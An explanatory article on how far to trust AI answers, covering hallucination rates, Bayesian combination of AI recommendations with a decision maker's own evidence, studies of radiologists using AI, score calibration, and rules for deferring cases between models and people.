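Of the questions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon didn't get right, it answered 4% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the share of wrong answers was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

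It would be a mistake to conclude that 51% of GPT-6 Astra's answers were wrong, because the rate leaves out all the questions that a model gets right. If a model gets a share *a* of all questions right and has a hallucination rate *h*, the chance that an answer it gives is right is

*a* / (*a* + *h* × (1 − *a*))

leaving partial answers aside. With a hallucination rate of 51%, this is 75% for a model that gets 60% of questions right, and 97% for a model that gets 95% right. A user needs both numbers to know how far to trust an answer.

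A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate in the firm's table, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, at 67. This implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, so the model with the best overall result guessed, rather than declined, on more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

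The rate also depends on the questions. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% for GPT-6 Astra isn't directly comparable with the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the test now focuses on hard questions, it doesn't show how often models guess in everyday use.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. A model that is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declined to answer. Whether it should have declined depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing because they don't penalise wrong answers. The net score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% sure.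 For someone checking whether two medicines are safe together, a wrong answer might do 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. That person would want the model to decline whenever it was less than 90% sure, and a model tuned to get the best net score would answer far too often.

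## Combining a recommendation with what the decision maker already knows

A doctor who has examined a patient usually has evidence that isn't in the screening tool's data. Suppose the doctor finds worrying symptoms and puts the chance of illness at 20%, and the tool then flags the patient. Of all flagged patients, 32% are ill, but that figure is calculated from the 5% base rate and doesn't include what the doctor found in the examination.

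If the symptoms and the flag are separate evidence, together they should raise the chance of illness further than either does alone, because each raises it well above 5%. The average of the two numbers, 26%, would therefore be too low.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1:4. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

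odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more likely a flag is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. The tool flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the ratio is 9. A flag raises the odds of illness from 1:4 to 9:4, a 69% chance. An all-clear has a ratio of 10% / 90%, or 1/9, so it would cut the odds to 1:36, a 2.7% chance.

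Multiplying by 9 is right only if the flag is new evidence. Suppose the doctor and the tool have both used the same blood test. The doctor's 20% already reflects the abnormal result, and the tool flagged the patient partly because of it, so multiplying by 9 counts the blood test twice. The correct ratio compares ill and healthy patients who looked the same to the doctor:

P(flag | ill, what the doctor knows) / P(flag | healthy, what the doctor knows)

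Suppose that, among patients with these symptoms and this blood result, the tool flags 90% of those who are ill and 30% of those who are healthy. The ratio is then 3, the odds become 3:4, and the chance of illness is 43%. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying ratios becomes addition, 3 is halfway from 1 to 9. The symptoms and blood result had therefore already provided half of the flag's evidence, so the evidence overlap is 50%.

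If the two errors are equally bad, the doctor should treat the patient at 69% but not at 43%. With the 9% threshold from the earlier example, the overlap doesn't change the decision, because both probabilities are far above 9%. Looking at the flag before the blood test doesn't solve the problem, because the blood test then adds less information.

Few doctors could guess how much a tool's evidence overlaps with their own, but a clinic can measure the overlap if doctors write down their estimates before they see the tool's output. The clinic can then look at the flagged patients to whom doctors had given about a 20% chance of being ill, and calculate the share who were ill. This gives the 43% without a likelihood ratio.

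### The added value of a recommendation

The added value of a recommendation is how much better a person's decisions could get if they used it perfectly, on top of what they already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define it as

added value = R(person's decisions and recommendation) − R(person's decisions)

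where R is the average payoff of a perfectly rational decision maker who sees only what is in the brackets. The person's own decisions stand in for their knowledge, because any information they use should affect what they decide. Information that a person has but ignores therefore counts as new.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a tool adds to a doctor's judgement. A tool that reproduced the doctor's every judgement would be as accurate as the doctor but add nothing. A tool that is no use alone can also become useful when combined with the doctor's judgement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When only one of them has assessed a patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of illness.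 If that is too low to justify treatment, either result alone doesn't help with the decision. But if their errors are independent, a patient whom both flag has an 83% chance of being ill.

Guo and colleagues tested whether added value predicts how much a model helps people. They asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI model's prediction. The two models they tested had almost the same average error (14.3% and 14.5%). One used all six facts that people saw about each house, including two labeled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. The other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers estimated that the best use of people's own guesses would still leave some error, which the first model could reduce by 4.6 percentage points and the second by only 2.0.

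The difference in practice was much smaller. People's average error fell by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second. (Both figures can exceed the added value because people hadn't been making the best use of their own information.) The first model's extra information gave it a clear lead, 6.9 points against 5.3, only when an explanation highlighted the facts behind that information. If the groups were of similar size, these figures imply that the second model did slightly better in the other conditions, reducing error by about 6.3 points against 5.9.

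A reanalysis of an earlier experiment, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, also shows people failing to use much of the available information. Guo and colleagues estimate that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information, and people's own judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

### When double counting does harm

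A person who ignores the overlap between their evidence and the AI's can do worse with a recommendation than without it. Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this happens. In the model, someone estimates a number, such as how many weeks a patient will take to recover. The evidence consists of many equally strong cues, such as test results. The person and the AI each average the cues they have, and some cues may belong to both. Here, the evidence overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

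The person knows how reliable both estimates are but combines them as if they had no cues in common, a mistake called correlation neglect. Let *g* be the strength of general knowledge about such patients, *h* the strength of the person's cues, and *a* the strength of the AI's cues, with *T* = *g* + *h* + *a*. The expected squared errors are

person alone: 1/(*g* + *h*)

AI alone: 1/(*g* + *a*)

person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

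The last term is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero.

Suppose a doctor has six cues, and general knowledge is as informative as six more. The doctor also has two-thirds of the AI's cues. The table gives the expected squared error, scaled so that an estimate from general knowledge alone has an error of 1.

| AI's cues | Shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, ignoring overlap | Doctor with AI, perfect use |
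| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

In the first row, the AI makes the doctor's estimate slightly worse. It contributes one new cue, but the doctor also counts two old ones twice. Perfect use would have cut the error by 0.017, which is the AI's added value, but the double counting adds 0.024. In the second row, the new cues reduce the error by more than the double counting increases it, and the doctor with the AI does better than either alone. In the last row, the AI has every cue the doctor has and three more, so the doctor can only make its estimate worse.

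Amin and colleagues prove that when less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the AI always improves the person's estimates. When the overlap is more than half, the AI does harm unless its strength exceeds

(2λ − 1) × (*g* + *h*)

which in the example is four cues. The doctor with the AI is the best option from there up to about 6.6 cues, after which the AI does better alone. There is also a level of overlap above which a person with the AI is never the best option:

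1/2 + *h*/(2(*g* + *h*))

In the example this is 75%. Above 75%, the doctor should work alone until the AI becomes better than the doctor, and then the AI should take over.

The researchers conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone unless people learn to use it better. But in their model, the AI stops improving once it has used every cue it has access to. If a doctor learns a lot from talking to patients and none of that reaches the AI, the AI may run out of cues before it reaches the point where it should decide alone.

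The exact thresholds depend on the strong assumptions that the quantity and the cues follow normal distributions, that errors count by their square, and that the person ignores the overlap completely and never learns from experience. When a doctor is deciding whether to treat, double counting does harm only if it pushes the estimate across the threshold for treating. The harm in the model can also be small. With the numbers above, an AI that only repeated some of the doctor's own cues could raise the error from 0.500 to at most 0.5625.

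Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap should stay roughly constant in a given field as AI improves, because a better AI picks up old and new cues in the same proportions. The overlap would change if the AI got access to a new kind of data, or if developers trained it to predict what people miss.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The best evidence on how professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own knowledge comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers showed them the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results), or with both.

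The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that estimates the probability of each possible finding from the X-ray alone. The radiologists knew this and had seen 50 examples of its output. They gave their own probability for each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 of them assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier reading. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In these two groups, the researchers could see how the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed.

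The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own assessment would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they clearly took them into account, because the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their assessments were no more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

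On average, the gains and losses from using the AI cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability that a finding was present, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few of its predictions were above 80% to show much about the effect of high ones. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been rightly confident that a finding was absent.

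"Accurate" here means in agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' probabilities averaged above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues had little choice but to use a panel, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. For example, doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only with imaging, surgery or an autopsy.

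The average of five specialists is probably a better guide than one radiologist, but the AI is marked wrong if it correctly detects something that all five miss. Judging against the panel may also make the clinical history look more useful than it is, because the specialists had read the same history. The main results still held when the researchers dropped the cases on which the panel was unsure, and when they used the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no.

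Radiologists' reports and AI models can sometimes be judged against test results instead of other radiologists' opinions. Guo and colleagues compared written reports and five AI models with the results of two blood tests for heart problems. The reports contained useful information that the models lacked, and vice versa, which supports the idea that the two can complement each other. The comparison can't show whether the same is true for a broken rib or a collapsed lung, because these blood tests don't detect them.

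### Two mistakes in using the AI

Agarwal and colleagues explain their results with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistakes:

log odds with the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log odds without the AI

A perfect radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1 and use a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap with their own evidence. The best fit to the data has *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and a likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated its prediction as independent of their own evidence even though both came from the same X-ray.

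If the doctor in the earlier example behaved like this, they would go from 20% to 34% after seeing the flag. The right answer was 69% if none of the evidence overlapped and 43% if half of it did. In the second case, the two mistakes partly cancel, because the doctor overestimates how much of the evidence is new but gives all of it too little weight.

When an AI's prediction and a decision maker's own judgment draw on some of the same information, the overlap can reverse the direction in which the prediction should move their estimate. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that is a reason for more concern. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed something suspicious, and the AI usually gives about 80% when such suspicions are correct. Then 30% is surprisingly low and should reassure the radiologist. A radiologist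 who ignores the overlap will become more worried instead.

The researchers could separate the two mistakes because giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse. Someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough will sometimes fail to change a decision they should have changed, but the evidence supports any change they do make. So the losses when the AI was uncertain must have another cause. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, whereas radiologists who accounted for the overlap would have lowered them.

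The researchers then grouped the assessments by how they would expect a radiologist who ignored the overlap to err. They measured error as the distance from the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
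| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes add up to almost exactly zero when weighted by how common they are. The researchers estimate that a perfect user would have improved in all three groups.

The weakest step is estimating the overlap. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so the researchers inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist, working without the AI, gave for all the findings. If a radiologist noticed something that also influenced the AI but didn't show up in those probabilities, the estimated overlap is wrong.

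People may not update by such a formula. In an early version of the radiology paper, the model with ignored overlap beat 11 alternatives, but it did less well in an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. Under the odds formula, the same evidence moves a 50% belief by more percentage points than a 5% belief. A likelihood ratio of 3, for example, raises 50% to 75% but 5% to only 14%. Participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of.

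A simpler rule predicted their answers better. Under this rule, a person moves part of the way to the nearest belief that is consistent with the recommendation. Someone at 10% who hears "over 21" might move halfway to 50%, ending at 30%, while someone at 80% wouldn't move. Radiologists who see exact probabilities may think differently from members of the public who see a two-way label. Even so, it would be unwise to treat 0.26 as the weight that people in general give to AI. The researchers measured the gains and losses in the radiology experiment directly, so those results don't depend on the formula.

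Decision makers may also change how much weight they give an AI's recommendations as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI deserved more weight, or stopped checking it so carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

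Some radiologists also combine evidence better than others. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 48% improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the experiment using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions, and counted an answer as right if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. By this measure, average accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in calibration. This makes sense, because someone who misjudges their own reliability starts the calculation with the wrong odds. But when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE) instead, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

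The two mistakes affect who should read each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest arrangement for airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI's prediction is free. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who made neither mistake would always look at the prediction in the cases they handled.

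The calculation supports hiding a good prediction from radiologists only as long as they keep making the same mistakes. It also covers only one finding at a time. It assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might read cases differently if they knew that the AI sends them only the difficult ones.

### When a calibrated score still misleads

Part of the radiologists' problem was that the AI's number meant different things depending on what they had already seen. This can happen even if the number is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the screening tool gives each of 200 patients a score of either 40% or 60%, and their doctor is either worried or not worried about each patient before seeing the score.

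| | Tool displays 40% | Tool displays 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor not worried | 2 of 50 ill (4%) | 44 of 50 ill (88%) |
| Doctor worried | 38 of 50 ill (76%) | 16 of 50 ill (32%) |

The scores are calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% are ill, as are 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. The doctor's worry is informative too, since 54% of the patients who worry the doctor are ill, compared with 46% of the others. Yet only 32% of the patients who worry the doctor and have the higher score are ill. This could happen if a harmless old scar tends to both worry the doctor and raise the score. Most patients with both warning signs would then have a scar rather than the disease, while most with only one would be ill.

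If the two errors are equally bad, the best policy is to treat patients when either the doctor is worried or the score is 60%, but not when both are true. This gives 36 wrong decisions. No sensible doctor would discover it without seeing the table, because a doctor who treats worrying patients with a score of 40% will surely treat those with a score of 60%. The best policy that follows this logic is to treat everyone except patients with a score of 40% who don't worry the doctor, which gives 54 wrong decisions.

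Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can happen with perfectly calibrated scores, and even when the score is the true probability given all the tool's data. They call a decision maker rational if a higher score or higher confidence of their own never makes them less willing to act. (Someone who knew the table could rationally break this rule, so the result is about people who don't have such data.)

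The problem disappears if the scores satisfy an alignment condition. If both the score and the doctor's own confidence that the patients are ill are at least as high in one group as in another, the share who are ill must also be at least as high. The table breaks this condition because the share falls from 88% to 32% when the score stays at 60% and the doctor's worry increases. The largest such fall, here 56 percentage points, is called the maximum alignment error.

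One remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. Before seeing the score, the doctor would record whether they were worried about the patient, and the tool would display 32% instead of 60% for the patients who worried them. But the tool would need recalibration for doctors who worry about different things.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in existing data from 471 Americans who received AI advice on four tasks, including recognising sarcasm and naming the city in a photograph. People raised their confidence more when the AI's score was higher, whatever they had thought before. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where the alignment was nearly perfect. The four tasks also differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was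 the reason.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment in which they controlled the alignment (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025). In it, 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw an AI's perfectly calibrated probability of red and could change the guess.

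The AI gave the same score to pairs of piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer. In the least aligned group, the researchers showed players too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. As a result, among piles with the same score, players tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 in a group shown an unbiased selection and 0.10 in a group shown a selection with the opposite bias. Each group had about 100 players.

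Among players whose first guess wasn't the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than those in the least aligned group. A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the least aligned group, but with scores the researchers had realigned using data from another 302 players. The realignment cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved players' choices by only about 2 points. The evidence for that improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

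The 2 points are the better guide to what a developer could achieve, because a developer can change a tool's scores but not what its users see. The 15 points may have a simpler explanation than the theorem. The biased cards in the least aligned group pulled players' first guesses towards the AI's score. When those players were wrong, the score more often matched their guess and gave them no reason to change their minds. Misalignment had barely lowered the limit that the theorem describes, since the best result a rational player could have achieved was almost the same in every group.

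## When to check first, and which cases to leave to the model

So far the doctor has had to choose between treating a patient and holding back, but people can often check a recommendation first. A doctor can order a biopsy, and someone using a chatbot can look up the official guidance. Checking takes time or money, so it makes sense only for some recommendations.

### When a check is worth its cost

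Suppose a check costs *k* and always gives the right answer. The doctor then treats exactly the patients who are ill, so the total cost is *k*. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × cFN, and treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cFP. The check is better than both when

*k*/cFN < *p* < 1 − *k*/cFP

If a needless treatment costs 1, a missed illness costs 10 and a check costs 0.5, the doctor should check patients whose chance of illness is between 5% and 50%. That includes the flagged patients, at 32%, but not those given an all-clear, at 0.6%. For the clinic's 1,000 patients, checking the 140 who are flagged costs 70 and the 5 missed cases cost 50, a total of 120. Treating every flagged patient without a check would bring the total to 145.

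If a miss costs 100, the lower limit falls to 0.5%, and the doctor should check the all-clears too, because 0.6% of them are wrong. Checking everybody costs 500, while checking only the flags costs 570, of which 500 comes from the 5 misses.

When a miss costs 10, a check is most valuable for a patient at the 9% action threshold, where treating and not treating both have an expected cost of 0.91. A check that costs more than 0.91 isn't worth doing for any patient.

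Most checks can also be wrong. Suppose this one detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly finds the disease in 10% of healthy ones, and its errors are unrelated to the tool's. If a miss again costs 10, the range of illness probabilities for which checking is worthwhile shrinks to between 6.6% and 21%. A flagged patient's probability is now above that range, so the doctor should treat them straight away. Treating has an expected cost of 0.68, compared with 0.89 for checking, which includes 0.50 for the check itself, 0.32 for the illness it might miss and 0.07 for the needless treatment it might cause.

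A fallible check can be worthless even if it is free. If a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, a clear result from this check lowers that chance to 10%. That is still above the threshold for treatment, so the doctor would treat the patient whatever the result.

A check is less useful if it repeats the tool's mistakes. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure has this problem, because the same model produces both answers.

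### Why people accept advice from a less accurate model

People can also check a recommendation by working out the answer themselves, but this takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effort can make it rational for people to accept advice from a model less accurate than they are.

In their model, a correct final answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and working out the answer costs λ in effort. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right. The expected payoffs are

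accept the AI's answer: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

work it out: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns $10, a wrong one loses $10, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer yourself is worth $2. That $2 is a tenth of the $20 difference between a right and a wrong answer, so someone who would be right 85% of the time alone should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. If a right answer earned $1,000 and a wrong one lost $1,000, the AI would have to be right at least 84.9% of the time.

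Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but it is a sensible way to save effort when the same person does the thinking and suffers from any mistakes. It becomes a problem when someone else suffers from them. For example, a patient would gladly have the doctor think harder to be 85% sure instead of 75%, but the doctor has to do the extra thinking.

The researchers propose paying people a bonus for correct answers they work out themselves. A bonus of λ/P_H, or $2.35 in the example, would remove the incentive to accept advice from a less accurate AI. An employer would have to estimate λ and P_H, which vary between people and tasks.

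They tested the idea on 180 Americans, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. Each person worked under one of three payment schemes, all with the same maximum payout.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
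| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus if the person worked it out | none | 3p | 6p |
| AI answers accepted | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus helped most on pictures that people tend to judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The bonus on every picture encouraged people to exploit it. They chose to work out the answer and then gave the AI's answer anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Sometimes they probably did agree with the AI, but several admitted doing it for the money.

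Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, but it is much less clear that the targeted bonus made them more accurate overall. Holstein and colleagues report the gain of one percentage point as highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance when comparing two groups of 60 people.

People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. They gave roughly 15.4 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by pictures completed), compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every picture. An employer who wanted the most correct answers in five minutes would have done better without the targeted bonus.

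### Advice that changes what people look up

In many jobs, people receive advice and then decide how much more to find out. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that correct advice can make the final decision worse in this situation, even if the person is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the advice means.

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat three types of patient, who look alike at first.

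| Type of patient | Share | Benefit of treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Unsuitable | 60% | −3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Removing more uncertainty costs more, so the doctor stops before being certain. The resulting treatment decisions have an average benefit of 0.364 per patient, and the investigation costs 0.244, which leaves a net benefit of 0.120.

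Now an AI identifies every severe patient without error. The doctor treats them immediately, for an average benefit of 0.10 × 3 = 0.300. A third of the remaining patients are low-risk and two-thirds are unsuitable, so treating them all would do harm. Investigating could still find the low-risk patients, but with no severe patients left to find, the benefit is too small to justify investigating, so the doctor sends all the remaining patients home.

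The average benefit has fallen from 0.364 to 0.300, or by about 18%, because low-risk patients whom the doctor would have found now go untreated. The doctor is still better off, with 0.300 and no investigation rather than 0.120 after investigating. The AI therefore harms patients on average if the doctor bears the cost of investigating, but benefits them if they pay for their own tests.

Whether advice can make decisions worse on average depends on a function G. For each belief a person might start with, G gives the average quality of their final decision after they investigate as much as they choose to. Advice moves the person from their original belief to one of several possible beliefs that average out to it. If G is convex, its average over those beliefs is never lower than its value at the original belief, so no advice can make decisions worse on average. If G isn't convex, some advice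 will make them worse on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that G is always convex when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, and the cost of investigating equals the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. The screening tool's flag therefore can't harm a rational doctor in this way if the doctor only wants to know whether a patient has the disease. It might if the doctor also had to work out which of several diseases the patient had.

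The harm can be small. In another example, a person sorts cases into three urgent categories, each worth 30 when correct, and a routine category worth 5. Advice that a case is probably routine makes the person focus less on telling the urgent categories apart, but it lowers the average value of the decisions by less than 1%. No such harm occurs when every category is worth the same and uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, the standard measure.

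More information from an AI can also make decisions worse before it makes them better. In the treatment example, the average benefit would be 0.332 if the AI gave advice for a randomly chosen half of the patients, but it is 0.300 when the AI gives advice for every patient. If the AI identified all three types perfectly, the benefit would rise to 0.600. A hospital that judged the AI only by how much information it provided would miss the drop from 0.332 to 0.300.

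Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations track whether people order fewer tests or review fewer records after seeing AI advice. Their paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how often the harm occurs in practice.

### Rules for handing over a case

An organisation can set a rule for which cases the model decides and which go to a person, instead of leaving people to decide when to check. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic rule for a system that can answer or reject a case. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and *c* for a rejection, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*.

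With two possible answers, this means the system rejects cases whose probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. This is the same range as for the doctor's check when both errors cost 1 and *k* equals *c*. The system doesn't need an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if *c* is 0.2, the system should give the same answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

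Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, but the person who takes over will be better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would hand those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Learning to defer means taking the person's strengths into account when choosing which cases to hand over.

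Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all errors are equally bad, it is best to defer to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case. If asking the expert has a cost, the rule first subtracts that cost, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, from the expert's chance of being right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right, the expert has a 75% chance, and asking costs a tenth as much as an error. Subtracting 10 percentage points from the expert's 75% leaves 65%, which is below 70%, so the model should answer.

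If an expert will handle some cases, the model can specialise in the others. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model is too simple to fit both. Training the model only on the smaller group and sending the larger group to the expert works better than training it for overall accuracy, which would make it poor on both groups.

These methods need records of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, and they usually assume that the expert will keep behaving the same way. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis leaves out changes in experts' behaviour and availability. It also warns that accountability can become unclear when a model and a person share a decision. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles changes in experts' availability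 by updating its rule for assigning cases as new ones arrive. On images labelled by people, its method was more accurate than the baseline and sent cases to better-suited experts.

The value of the time it takes to ask a specialist can also change, rising when the emergency department is full. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, train a model to predict what will happen if the AI decides alone, or if a person decides after seeing its advice in a particular form. A hospital can then enter the current value of a specialist's time and get a new rule for when to ask, without retraining the model. The method also accounts for the way people's answers can change with how the advice is presented. It did as well as or better than the alternatives in three tests, though one used simulated human responses.

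### Choosing what to automate and what to show

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a simpler way to divide the work. It relies on one curve, V(*x*), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI score of *x*. If the AI decided alone, its chance of being right would be *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide the cases where that chance is higher than V(*x*), and people should decide the rest.

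The researchers estimated the curve by asking 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw the probability that a statement was true according to GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. Here is the rule at three scores.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of a person who sees the score | Who should decide |
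| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People were more accurate than the AI when its score was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. If asking a person cost 5% as much as an error, a person should decide only when they are at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI. A statement with a score of 57% would go to a person, because people are 7 points more accurate there, but one with a score just under 69% would not.

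The curve also helps a designer decide how much of the AI's information to show. If the curve is convex, showing people the exact score is at least as good as showing a vaguer signal. The estimated curve was approximately convex. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement scored 100% than on one scored 50%. But the lost effort mattered less than the information they gained from the score.

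The researchers used the curve to predict how accurate five policies would be, then tested them on new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with the AI's score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
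| People decide everything with a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI improved on that slightly, but showing people the AI's score on their cases made almost no further difference. The researchers estimate that the best possible combination of people's judgements and the AI's scores would have been right only 75.3% of the time, so a more elaborate system could have added little.

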